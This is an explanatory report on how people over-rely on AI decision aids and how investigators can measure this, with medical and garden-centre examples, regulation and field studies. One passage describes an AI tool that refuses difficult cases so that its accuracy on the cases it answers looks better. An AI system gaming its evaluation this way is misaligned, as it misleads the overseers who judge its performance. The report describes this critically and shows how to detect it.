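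A busy user can tick a box marked "I have checked this result" without checking anything. The garden centre could instead ask the adviser to enter whether the soil is wet or dry before the app accepts "blight". The adviser could still guess, so the owner would have to check the entries against the pots.

### Confidence figures and withheld advice

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that a confidence figure helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make the decisions they reached with it more accurate. In the Beijing knee-scan study, the AI's low-confidence advice did more harm than good even when the confidence figure was shown.

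Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, suggest requiring users to "check the AI's work" when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. This would take less time than checking everything, but it relies on the model's mistakes clustering below the threshold.

The tool can also withhold its answer, which would have reduced total errors slightly in the knee-scan study. But withholding answers can make a tool look better without helping anyone. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for manufacturers, describes two imaginary skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model. One rejects more photographs as poor quality and so scores higher on the rest, but many of the rejected photographs may be good pictures of difficult cases.

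Suppose the garden centre's app answers all 100 leaf photographs and gets 90 right. A new version refuses 20 of them and gets 76 of the other 80 right, so its accuracy on the photographs it answers rises to 95%. If advisers follow the new version where it answers and get 12 of the 20 refused photographs right on their own, they get 88 right in total. Advisers who always followed the old version would get 90, because it got 14 of those 20 right. Withholding advice helps only where users do better without it, and an investigator can check this only by scoring the refused cases too. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases a tool refuses and recalculating its accuracy as if it had got all of them wrong.

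### Explanations

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether users notice bad advice when they can see the model's reasons for it, as many designers expect. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose written cases of hospital patients with help from an AI that had analysed the chest X-rays. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' unaided performance when an ordinary model was used with explanations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). It fell by 11.3 points with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

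The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the model's prediction. For the biased models, the images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians who saw these images still lost 9.1 points of accuracy, not significantly better than the 11.3 points lost without them. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant, conclude that the prediction was unreliable and then make the diagnosis without it.

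Images meant to explain an AI's predictions added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons in a study described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The surgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with the explanatory images as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the images. The second increase was not statistically significant, even though reading the scans a third time could have raised accuracy by itself. The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated such images highly for clarity and trustworthiness, but those ratings don't show that the images improved clinicians' decisions.

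Language models can give written explanations for their answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists each worked through 20 cases. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The last column below covers cases where both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

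| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy of the model alone | Gain over the control group, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often they gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
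| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Radiologists did best when the model showed step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column provides little support for that conclusion, because radiologists repeated the model's wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the gain probably came from the model's better accuracy, since it got one more case in 20 right when it wrote out its reasoning.

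The researchers tried to remove the model's contribution in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still performed best. When they kept only the cases that the model got entirely right or entirely wrong in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. However, this second analysis also excluded the cases where the formats differed most.

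The 80% for the ranked list is the most worrying figure. Doctors use such lists to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early, yet radiologists who saw a list usually gave its first entry even when it was wrong. The comparison between formats is rough because the model made mistakes on different cases in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone. Still, a maker who wants to show alternatives should test whether users read past the first one.

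Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words and the plain ones 63, so someone who reads 240 words a minute would spend about half a minute longer on each case.

Research on explanations in general is consistent with this. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which explanations often made very little difference to over-reliance, while designs that made people think could reduce it. A maker therefore cannot count an explanation as a safeguard until a test with planted errors shows that users catch more of them with the explanation than without it.

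### Showing the current mode

A mode is a setting that changes what the same control or display means. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in the dark descended too steeply and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots set the descent with a knob that had two modes. In one, the number they entered was an angle in degrees, and in the other it was a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute. The display showed "−3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "−33" for 3,300 feet per minute.

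The approach called for an angle of about 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet per minute at the aircraft's speed, but the aircraft was descending at about 3,300 feet per minute. French investigators could not establish exactly what the crew had done but considered confusion between the modes a likely explanation. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits, so that "−3300" no longer resembled an angle. Both pilots had been trained in the two modes, and making the numbers look different would probably have helped more than further training.

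AI tools have modes too. A hospital can often choose how readily a tool raises a flag, which is called its operating point. For example, the screening tool used on 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, could have a stricter setting as well as the original one.

| Setting | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is ill | Chance that an unflagged person is ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
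| Sensitive | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8% | 1 in 892 |
| Strict | 60 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 38% | 1 in 246 |

The flag looks the same on both settings. A doctor who believes the tool is on the sensitive setting when it is on the strict one will dismiss flags that deserve attention and be too reassured by clear results. The FDA's draft asks manufacturers to explain how users can tell which setting is active. An investigator can test whether users can tell by showing them a result from each setting and asking which setting produced it and how likely the patient is to be ill.

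### Redesign or training

Organisations often propose training first because it requires no change to the product. A redesigned screen reaches every user each time they use the tool, while people forget training and new staff may miss it. But training can be better when users lack knowledge that no screen could supply, such as how to diagnose a leaf without the app.

Few randomised trials have tested whether AI literacy courses reduce over-reliance. In one of the planted-error trials, physicians still over-relied on the AI after a 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

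Experiments have tested much shorter interventions. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 students classified images of invented tissue samples by which of two colours was more common. An AI gave them advice on 60 images and was wrong about all ten images that had one particular mix of colours. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong, told another that 80% was correct, and gave a third no figure.

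Students in the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors on the ten images than those who received no figure, but the difference was statistically significant only in the later part of the assisted task. The two wordings did not differ significantly. A warning is easy to give and seems to help a little, but in the third experiment, people who received a general warning about AI errors still made more mistakes than people who worked without the biased AI.

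Warnings may also make people too suspicious. The AI in the first experiment was wrong 17% of the time. Students given no figure later estimated its error rate at 22% on average, those told "20% wrong" at 27%, and those told "80% correct" at 35%. An organisation that issues such a warning should check that staff have not started to reject good advice.

Letting people experience a tool's failures may work better than telling them about the risk. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The sample was small, and the study does not show how long the effect lasts.

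An investigator can compare the two remedies by randomly assigning users to one of four groups, which use either the old or the new screen, with or without training. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether the benefit of training had faded.

### A usability test for a safety-relevant tool

To find out whether a finished product is safe to use, makers of medical devices run a usability test, in which people like the intended users carry out realistic tasks with the final design. Experiments on single features do not show whether the whole product is safe. The FDA's human-factors guidance describes usability testing in detail, and the method also works for tools outside medicine.

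The maker first lists the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. For software that flags suspected strokes, these might include noticing a flag, reading an unflagged scan with the usual care, and rejecting a flag that the scan does not support. The last two matter because a test with only correct outputs cannot reveal over-reliance. The maker also writes down what counts as success in each task before anyone takes part.

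Participants have to represent the people who will use the tool. The FDA recommends at least 15 from each distinct group, so a device for both nurses and patients should be tested with at least 30 people. The maker's employees should not normally take part. Participants should receive the same training as real users, if any. Some time should then pass before the test so that they can forget part of the training. An hour may be enough in some cases, but others require a day or more.

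Test conditions should resemble real work. A stroke team that will use the software at night, with the phone ringing, may perform very differently when tested in a quiet office with nothing else to do.

Observers record every use error and every close call, in which a participant makes a mistake but recovers before it could do harm. Some critical knowledge can't be observed in behaviour, such as knowing that the software cannot rule out a stroke, so the observers ask about it with open, neutral questions. Afterwards they interview each participant about every error. The interview cannot replace observation, because people may make several errors without noticing any of them and have no complaints.

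The analysis looks for the cause of each error instead of calculating a pass rate. Suppose two of 15 doctors miss a flag, one because its colour is faint and the other because a message covered it. A report of "87% success" would hide two defects that need different repairs. The FDA does not accept rewritten instructions or a promise of "additional training" as a fix without new test data showing that it works. When a maker redesigns a product already on sale, the agency also suggests showing participants the old and new versions together and asking whether the change could cause new difficulties.

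Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants encounters it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of users affected | Chance that 15 participants reveal it | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 2% | 26% | 149 |

Even if none of the 15 participants makes a particular error, the true rate could be as high as about 18%. An error that affects 2% of users will probably not appear in the test, but if 5,000 people use the tool, about 100 will be prone to it. These calculations assume that participants behave as they would at work. People who know they are being watched may check more carefully, and an afternoon's test cannot show what they will do after a year in which the tool has nearly always been right.

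### What the rules require

IEC 62366-1, the international standard that requires medical-device makers to design against use errors, also sets out how to find those errors and test the resulting design. Emergo by UL's *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023) calls it a general blueprint that regulators outside the United States widely accept, and the Johner Institute lists it among the standards that the American regulator recognises.

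In the United States, the FDA's revised human-factors guidance now has a companion document on how much evidence a device maker has to submit, finalized on 29 May 2026 and in use since 1 August. The FDA's public briefing *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) explains the document's three categories. A maker submits a short statement if a change to the device does not affect how people use it. If the device has no critical tasks, or the change affects none, the maker submits a reasoned justification. The maker submits a full report with test results when critical tasks are involved and the history and complexity of the interface make new evidence necessary.

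One of the officials' examples shows a weakness in applying their categories to AI. A maker improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but doesn't change the screen, so it only has to submit a short statement. But Dell'Acqua's model predicts that people will check a tool less as it improves, so changing the algorithm alone can change how they use it. The categories govern only what a maker submits, so a careful company can still retest the software with users.

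The FDA's 2025 draft, which deals with AI more directly, advises makers to test whether users can find, understand and apply the information a device gives them. It warns that poorly designed explanations can "significantly mislead users" and that disclosing a serious risk may not be enough to control it. Henry and Forton think the draft asks some makers to compare people using the AI with people using a similar device without AI. That comparison would show whether the AI improves decisions, which a test of the screen alone does not. All of these FDA documents are recommendations, and makers can meet the underlying legal requirements in other ways.

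The European Union's AI Act covers more than medicine. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that human overseers can interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias.

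These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. These systems include tools that screen job applicants. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

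The Act sets no minimum standard for how well human oversight must work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* similarly criticizes current legislation for not defining what adequate supervision requires. A provider might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a notice warning users about it, although such warnings helped only a little in the experiments.

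## Checking whether users had a say in the design

A tool can pass a usability test and still fail at work, because the maker chooses the tasks in the test. If nobody asked the users what their work involves, the tool may give them information they don't need, or give it too late. Even with a clear screen, the garden centre's app would be useless if the diagnosis appeared after the customer had paid and left.

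### Signs that the designers misjudged the work

| What the designers got wrong | Sign in use | Another possible cause of the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| The tool answers a question nobody has | People stop opening it, or decide the same way whatever the output | Users have never heard of the tool |
| The answer comes after the decision | Time records show the output arriving after the order; people dismiss it and change nothing | The advice is wrong |
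| The tool adds work for people with no time | Use drops in busy hours, and staff fill in its forms after the shift | Staff are still learning the tool |
| The tool assumes information people lack | Nearly everyone at a site leaves the same field blank or the same alert unresolved | Staff could get the information but skip it |

Bruce (2026) reports in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* that health systems are dropping AI tools that patients ignored. That fits the first row, but an investigator would still have to ask the patients why they ignored the tools.

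Designers who consult users can make the same mistakes, so these signs don't prove that the designers left users out. To find out, the investigator needs the design records, which should show whom the designers spoke to, what those people asked for and what changed as a result.

### How AI Consult changed

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Penda developed its advice tool, AI Consult. The first version, in February 2024, was a button in the medical records software. A clinician who wanted a second opinion pressed it, chose a topic and received comments from a language model.

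Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses above neutral and found none unsafe. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the audit found many cases where they had not acted on correct, practical advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reported even lower use, at 56,050 uses in 258,106 visits (21.7%) between February and October 2024. Use rose from 4% to 47% over that period and may have reached 60% later, since Penda did not replace this version until January 2025.

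The same study, which also used interviews and focus groups with staff, concluded that overconfident clinicians underuse a tool they have to ask for. A clinician who is wrong but feels sure has no reason to press the button. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that asking for help interrupted the conversation with the patient.

The second version checks every visit in the background and responds with a colour. Green means no concern, yellow is advice the clinician may open, and red is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge. Penda's quality team wrote the specification, and its quality and IT staff did much of the early testing. Frontline clinicians took part in live testing, and in the first month of use Penda surveyed them, held online discussions and watched them work at every clinic.

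Penda changed the tool's timing because of what it learned in testing. It first considered running the tool when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs when the clinician moves on from a section of the record. This was still too late for clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to adapt their routine to the tool by writing during the visit.

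Testing also changed which problems triggered a red alert. Early versions raised too many red alerts for details missing from the patient's history, and clinicians would have had to write notes very differently to act on them all. Penda loosened the criteria for these alerts but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. In the first month, clinicians also received alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, although Penda does not routinely measure children's blood pressure.

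Loosening a rule because users dislike it can make a tool better or worse. Suppose a strict setting flags 30 real omissions in 100 visits, but clinicians who are tired of pop-ups correct only 6 of them. If a lenient setting flags 12 and clinicians correct 9, the lenient setting prevents more errors. If clinicians had corrected 20 under the strict setting, loosening it would have made the tool worse.

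Third, Penda changed how the tool interrupted people. The first design had only red pop-ups, so Penda added the yellow category for less serious problems. It added a green tick because clinicians were pausing in case a warning was coming. Engineers also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert set off a check of unfinished notes, which produced another alert. Watching clinicians at work then showed that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

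These details can matter a great deal. During the first month, an infant with a fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts were not reliably visible then, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

### The 2025 study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran silently so that Penda could see what it would have flagged. The study reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. The larger total seems to come from two swapped digits in the size of one group, and the error makes no real difference to the results.

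A panel of 108 doctors assessed the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals. The second period began on 1 March, when Penda started what it calls active deployment. Colleagues explained the tool and coached each other, and managers showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers.

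| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active support began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the second period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. At the start, clinicians with and without the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, counting the alerts that those without it never saw. That share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The share of visits where the tool's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool but not in the other group, so clinicians with the tool seem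 to have learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared.

Longer notes may explain part of the improvement. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote more, and the doctors judged only the written record, so some "errors" in the other group may have been things the clinician did but didn't write down. Visits with the tool also took about a quarter longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, which is a heavy burden in a busy clinic.

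OpenAI makes GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult. It paid for the study, employed several of its authors, chose the doctors who marked the records and advised on the tool's further development. These doctors did not know who had used the tool, so they had little opportunity to favour it. The later randomised trial found no significant difference in treatment failure, but it did find better clinical decisions, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

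### Whether user involvement caused the improvement

The study compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Nobody used a version designed without clinicians, so the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors reflects the combined effect of the model, the redesign and the coaching.

Comparing the first month with the later period does not separate them either, because Penda was still repairing the tool in the first month, coaching began in the second, and clinicians gained practice throughout. The increase may also be partly due to chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that if the tool's true effect had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a change as large as the one for diagnosis about 18% of the time, and as large as the one for treatment about 7% of the time.

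A designer could have made some of the changes without consulting users. Korom and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians followed automatic advice more often than advice they had to request, so a designer who knew this research could have removed the button. But the designer couldn't have learned from a textbook that Penda doesn't routinely measure children's blood pressure, or that its clinicians explain the plan before sending a patient to the pharmacy. Users, or someone who watches them work, can supply these facts.

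### Call screeners with little influence

Users of the child-neglect risk score in Allegheny County had much less influence. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, roughly five years after the county introduced the tool. The screeners judge whether a child is safe now, but the score predicts the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. One screener said the prediction had "very little to do with immediate safety". Another pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so the agency's involvement with a family raises the risk that the score predicts.

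The mismatch was deliberate, because the county wanted a longer-term forecast to complement the screeners' focus on the present. But it did not make clear how screeners should combine the two. It also told staff little about how the score worked, because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the result they wanted. Staff made a game of guessing scores, and one screener asked the researchers which facts the tool used.

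A supervisor who wants to dismiss a report with a score of 18 or more out of 20 has to enter the reasons in a text box, which the county also intended to use for collecting feedback. Staff said they often heard nothing back, or received an explanation of why the score was right. One said, "The input does not feel like a two-way street," and some stopped giving feedback.

Workers had some say in the design. In 2018 the county added the type of allegation to the model because they wanted it. But they could only choose from a fixed list of types, which left out most of what they learned on the phone. Years later, some still believed that allegations had little effect on the score.

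Most of the staff said the score played a minor part in their decisions, which is the sign in the table's first row. But their accounts were not entirely reliable. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, then switched from dismissing a report to investigating it while a researcher watched, because the score was high. Kawakami and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which workers reliably caught erroneous scores, so the workers' scepticism may have protected some families. The interviews did not measure errors and can't show that designing the tool with the screeners would have led to better decisions.

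The Allegheny tool was not unusual for its field. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), a survey of research on American child-welfare algorithms, found only one study that asked workers about their concerns and needs. *AI Mismatches* (2025) uses the Allegheny tool as a test case for a method for spotting such gaps before anyone builds a system.

### Whom to involve, when and with what power

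A tool may also change the work of people who don't use it. Allegheny's caseworkers never see the score, but they have to investigate the families it sends them, and some complained to a supervisor about the extra cases. A design group of only call screeners would have missed this. Seeking out people who avoid the tool also helps. All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered Penda's survey said it improved care, but 21 others did not reply.

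Managers and senior clinicians can't always speak for frontline staff. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) reports that workers at three American health systems, including HCA Healthcare, help shape AI investments and the design of tools. In the same week, Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarised a Wired investigation in which HCA nurses complained about Timpani, a tool that schedules their shifts. A Florida nurse and union leader requested 50 particular shifts over four months and received different ones more than half the time. Nurses said they now spend more time swapping shifts and appealing against schedules, which matches the third row of the table. Both reports can be accurate, because the staff who advise on new tools may not be the ones who work the shifts.

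User involvement is most useful before anyone has decided what the tool will do. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a display for child-welfare screeners, whose designers first watched screeners in a Colorado county make decisions without a model. They found that a team usually made the decision after a minute or two of discussion, so a display that one person had to study at length would not have suited the work. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) points out that some effects appear only after long use, so early involvement is not enough by itself.

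*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes users' power as ranging from answering questions to owning the project. An investigator can ask who can change the tool and who can stop it, then check the answers with frontline staff. HCA says that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final scheduling decisions. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a critical report from the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional nurse, based on several real ones, who can't find anyone on staff able to override the schedule. If nurses at a real hospital can't name the person who can change a shift, the leaders' authority does little to help them.

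Users' freedom to disagree with a tool also depends on what happens to them when they do. In Allegheny County, an analytics team tracked overrides, and some staff sent families for investigation against their own judgment to avoid being accused of not using the tool. Penda's clinicians could leave any red alert unresolved, but each one counted against them when they were ranked against their peers. One clinician complained that AI Consult flagged injections red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, which makes its ranking easier to defend. The ranking would be fairer if it left out overrides that a reviewer judged correct, because counting them rewards clinicians for over-relying on the tool.

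### The charge that consultation is token

Critics argue that consultation often gives users an appearance of influence while others make the decisions. *Power to the People?* (2022) cites a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "participate" through every person and ends with "they profit". Delgado and colleagues found evidence of this problem in 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI. Most of the projects consulted people on particular details instead of letting them make key design decisions. Researchers they interviewed wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time and money, and some projects replaced the people affected with stand-ins, including algorithms. Such stand-ins are risky, since the simulated patients in the Oxford chatbot experiment did not behave like real ones.

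The criticism fairly describes who holds power, but consulting users on details can still prevent errors. Penda's leaders decided to build AI Consult and roll it out, but clinicians influenced its timing, thresholds and display, which helped determine whether anyone read the advice. Limited consultation works much less well when the tool is designed for the wrong task. Allegheny's screeners could get a new input added, but they could not change what the score predicted.

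To tell whether consultation was more than token, an investigator can look for a user request that the designers granted but would have preferred to refuse, such as one that delayed the launch or removed a feature they liked. If users won only changes that suited the designers, they probably had little power.

There is little evidence that user involvement itself reduces errors. *User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings*, a study listed on Google's research site, followed the introduction of an AI search tool for medical records, in which users were closely involved. After three months, 163 of 176 users (93%) had adopted the AI features, and users reported greater satisfaction and more time saved. These results measure use and opinion rather than errors, and users can be satisfied with a tool that misleads them.

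A direct test would compare two versions of a tool built on the same model, one revised with users and the other by designers alone. Clinics would receive one version at random, with the same training and coaching, and reviewers would count the errors made with each version. None of these studies made that comparison. An organisation could run a smaller test the next time users ask for a change, by making the change for a randomly chosen half of the staff and comparing the two halves' errors.

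## Observing use and analysing usage records

Usability tests and design meetings take place away from ordinary work. To learn how people use a tool day to day, an investigator can watch them work and analyse the tool's usage records. Observation can explain people's behaviour in a few dozen cases, while the records cover every case but contain little information about why people acted as they did.

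### Watching people work

The investigator should choose which site to visit, because an organisation will tend to offer its best one. If the garden centre belongs to a chain, good candidates are the branches that override the app most and least often, and one where staff have almost stopped using it. The visits should include a quiet weekday, a Saturday in May and a shift with temporary staff, because people take different shortcuts when they are busy or new.

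Observation should come before interviews, because an adviser who has just answered questions about checking the soil will probably keep checking it all afternoon. The observer notes the time, what the screen showed, what the adviser did next and any interruption, and records guesses about the reasons separately.

The investigator should pay particular attention to workarounds, the unofficial ways people get past an obstacle. Users might carry every plant to the window because the desk is too dark for the app, which makes the app more accurate, or enter "dry" for every pot to get past the soil question, which defeats a safeguard. Both workarounds point to something the maker could fix. People will hide workarounds if they expect a reprimand, so the investigator should agree with managers beforehand not to pass on names.

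In the interview, asking about one specific event, such as the last time the adviser disagreed with the app, is better than asking "Do you usually check the app's answer?", which can lead people to describe how they would like to work. The interviewer goes through the event in order, covering what the adviser saw, already knew and did. The psychologist John Flanagan described this approach in 1954 as the critical incident technique. People tend to remember dramatic events, so the investigator can also pick an ordinary case from yesterday's records and compare the adviser's account with what the app stored.

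People behave differently when someone is watching, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial on AI in colonoscopy, raises it as a possible problem for randomised trials. Repeated visits help because people get used to an observer. Usage records can show whether people still act differently when observed. If advisers open the app's soil guide for 60% of plants on days with an observer and 25% on other days, the observer has not seen their normal routine.

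### An eye-screening tool in Thai clinics

An early and influential field study of medical AI took place in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google Health had built a model that could find signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

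*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses in 11 clinics used the system for eye screening. The researchers visited regularly over eight months, watched screenings and interviewed the nurses. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, reports several of the problems they found. *Adding a human perspective to AI*, in NZ Optics, reports another, listed in the last row of the table below.

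| What records alone could show | What the researchers learned in the clinics |
|---|---|
| The tool rejected more than a fifth of the images | Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light |
| Nurses submitted some eyes more than once | They were retaking or editing rejected pictures, some of which they believed showed healthy eyes |
| A clinic screened only ten patients in two hours | The pictures uploaded slowly over a poor connection, and patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. |
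| Some patients did not take part | Some nurses discouraged them, because a referral could cost them time, money and travel |

The tool rejected poor images to protect its accuracy. Anyone whose image it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. The researchers changed this rule during the study, and eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). When the tool worked, nurses could identify a patient who needed treatment and refer them at once.

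Later studies suggest that the model's accuracy on real patients was not the main problem. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, reported that the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, some because of unreadable images or poor eyesight.

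Rejected images remain a problem elsewhere. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, found that between 3% and 24% of images were unusable in the studies that reported a rate. In another study it covers, the AI rejected 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. Cataracts and small pupils often spoiled the images, so better lamps would not prevent every rejection.

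A tool can also reject too few images. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study from India, human graders could not assess 50 of 686 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts. The AI rejected only four. A manager who compared only rejection rates would prefer this tool, although a reading from an unreadable image may falsely reassure a patient. Experts therefore have to examine both the images a tool rejects and the ones it accepts.

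### What usage records can measure

Most software keeps a log of what people do with it. Four measures are particularly useful for studying reliance.

| Measure | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, the share of outputs that users reject or replace | People who have stopped questioning the tool, or stopped listening to it | It also changes when the tool gets better or worse |
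| Time to acceptance | Answers accepted faster than anyone could check them | The user may have examined the case before opening the tool, or left the screen open during a conversation |
| Edits to a drafted text | Long drafts that users sign without changing a word | The draft may be right, or the user may correct it later in another program |
| Checks opened, such as a cited source or the original image | Users who never look at the evidence | They may check in a way the software cannot record, such as looking in the pot |

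To interpret these figures, the investigator needs the model version, the output as displayed and the time of each action. Averages can hide important differences, such as a decline in responsiveness within each shift, so it helps to break the figures down by user, hour and type of case. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which people accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, and in which doctors became less responsive to an AI's prompts over a series of colonoscopies.

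A rising override rate may look like user fatigue when the tool is getting worse. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a prediction model, used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration, that produced more false alarms over time. Suppose 40 of every 100 alerts are right in January and 25 in June. Users who judged every alert perfectly would raise their override rate from 60% to 75%. A fall in the number of alerts reaching doctors can also mislead, because sorting alerts beforehand can move the work to someone else.

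### What a high acceptance rate means

Suppose advisers at two garden centres use an app to diagnose plants, and at each centre they accept 950 of its 1,000 diagnoses. The app may be very good, or the advisers may have stopped checking its answers. The acceptance rate can't show which is true at either centre, so the owner asks a plant pathologist to diagnose a sample of the cases without seeing the app's answers or the advisers' decisions. For each centre, the sample contains all 50 overridden cases and 100 accepted cases chosen at random. A simple random sample of 150 cases from one centre would include only about seven or eight overrides.

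| | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the 100 accepted cases sampled | 2 | 16 |
| Estimated wrong answers among all 950 accepted | 19 | 152 |
| Wrong answers among the 50 overridden | 40 | 10 |
| Estimated accuracy of the app | 94% | 84% |
| Share of the app's wrong answers that advisers rejected | 40 of 59 (68%) | 10 of 162 (6%) |

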